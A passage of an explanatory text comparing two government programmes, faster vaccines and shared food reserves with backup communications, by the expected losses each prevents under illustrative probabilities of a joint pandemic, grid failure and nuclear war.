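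Suppose a pandemic causes 100 units of loss, a grid failure 10, a nuclear war 1,000 and all three together 10,000. The government can afford one of two programmes. Faster vaccine development would cut pandemic losses by a tenth, saving 0.2 units a year on average. Food reserves and backup communications would cut the losses from any single disaster by 2%, saving 0.1 units a year, and would cut the losses from a triple disaster by 20%.

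If the chance of a triple disaster is 0.3 in a million, the extra saving from the shared programme is negligible and vaccines are the better choice. At 62 in a million, the shared programme saves about 0.23 units a year in total, which makes it slightly better than vaccines. The two options are equal at about 50 in a million. Even the rarest and weakest campaigns in the earlier table leave the risk above that, at 54 in a million, so the link between war and the grid, rather than the adversary, changes the decision.

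Vaccines would again be the better choice if the annual chance of nuclear war were only 0.05%, or if the reserves worked badly in a real triple disaster. The reserves could work badly because food depots need fuel for their lorries and a backup network may depend on the same power supply as the main one. If the shared programme cut the losses from a triple disaster by only 5%, it would save 0.13 units a year. The charity evaluator GiveWell lists larger stockpiles of food and supplies among the ways to prepare for shocks of all kinds, but says it lacks a strong understanding of how more funding for work on global catastrophic risks would reduce those risks. The 20% is therefore as much a guess as the campaign figures.

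Average losses may also be the wrong measure. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that they aren't enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extra weight to the extremes. If the government counted each unit lost in a triple disaster as two, the shared programme would be better at anything above about 25 in a million.

A defence against a single hazard can also be the best choice when the joint risk is high. If the same money could cut the chance of nuclear war by a tenth, it would save about 0.35 units a year, more than either of the other programmes. Most of that saving would come from preventing wars that happen without a pandemic.
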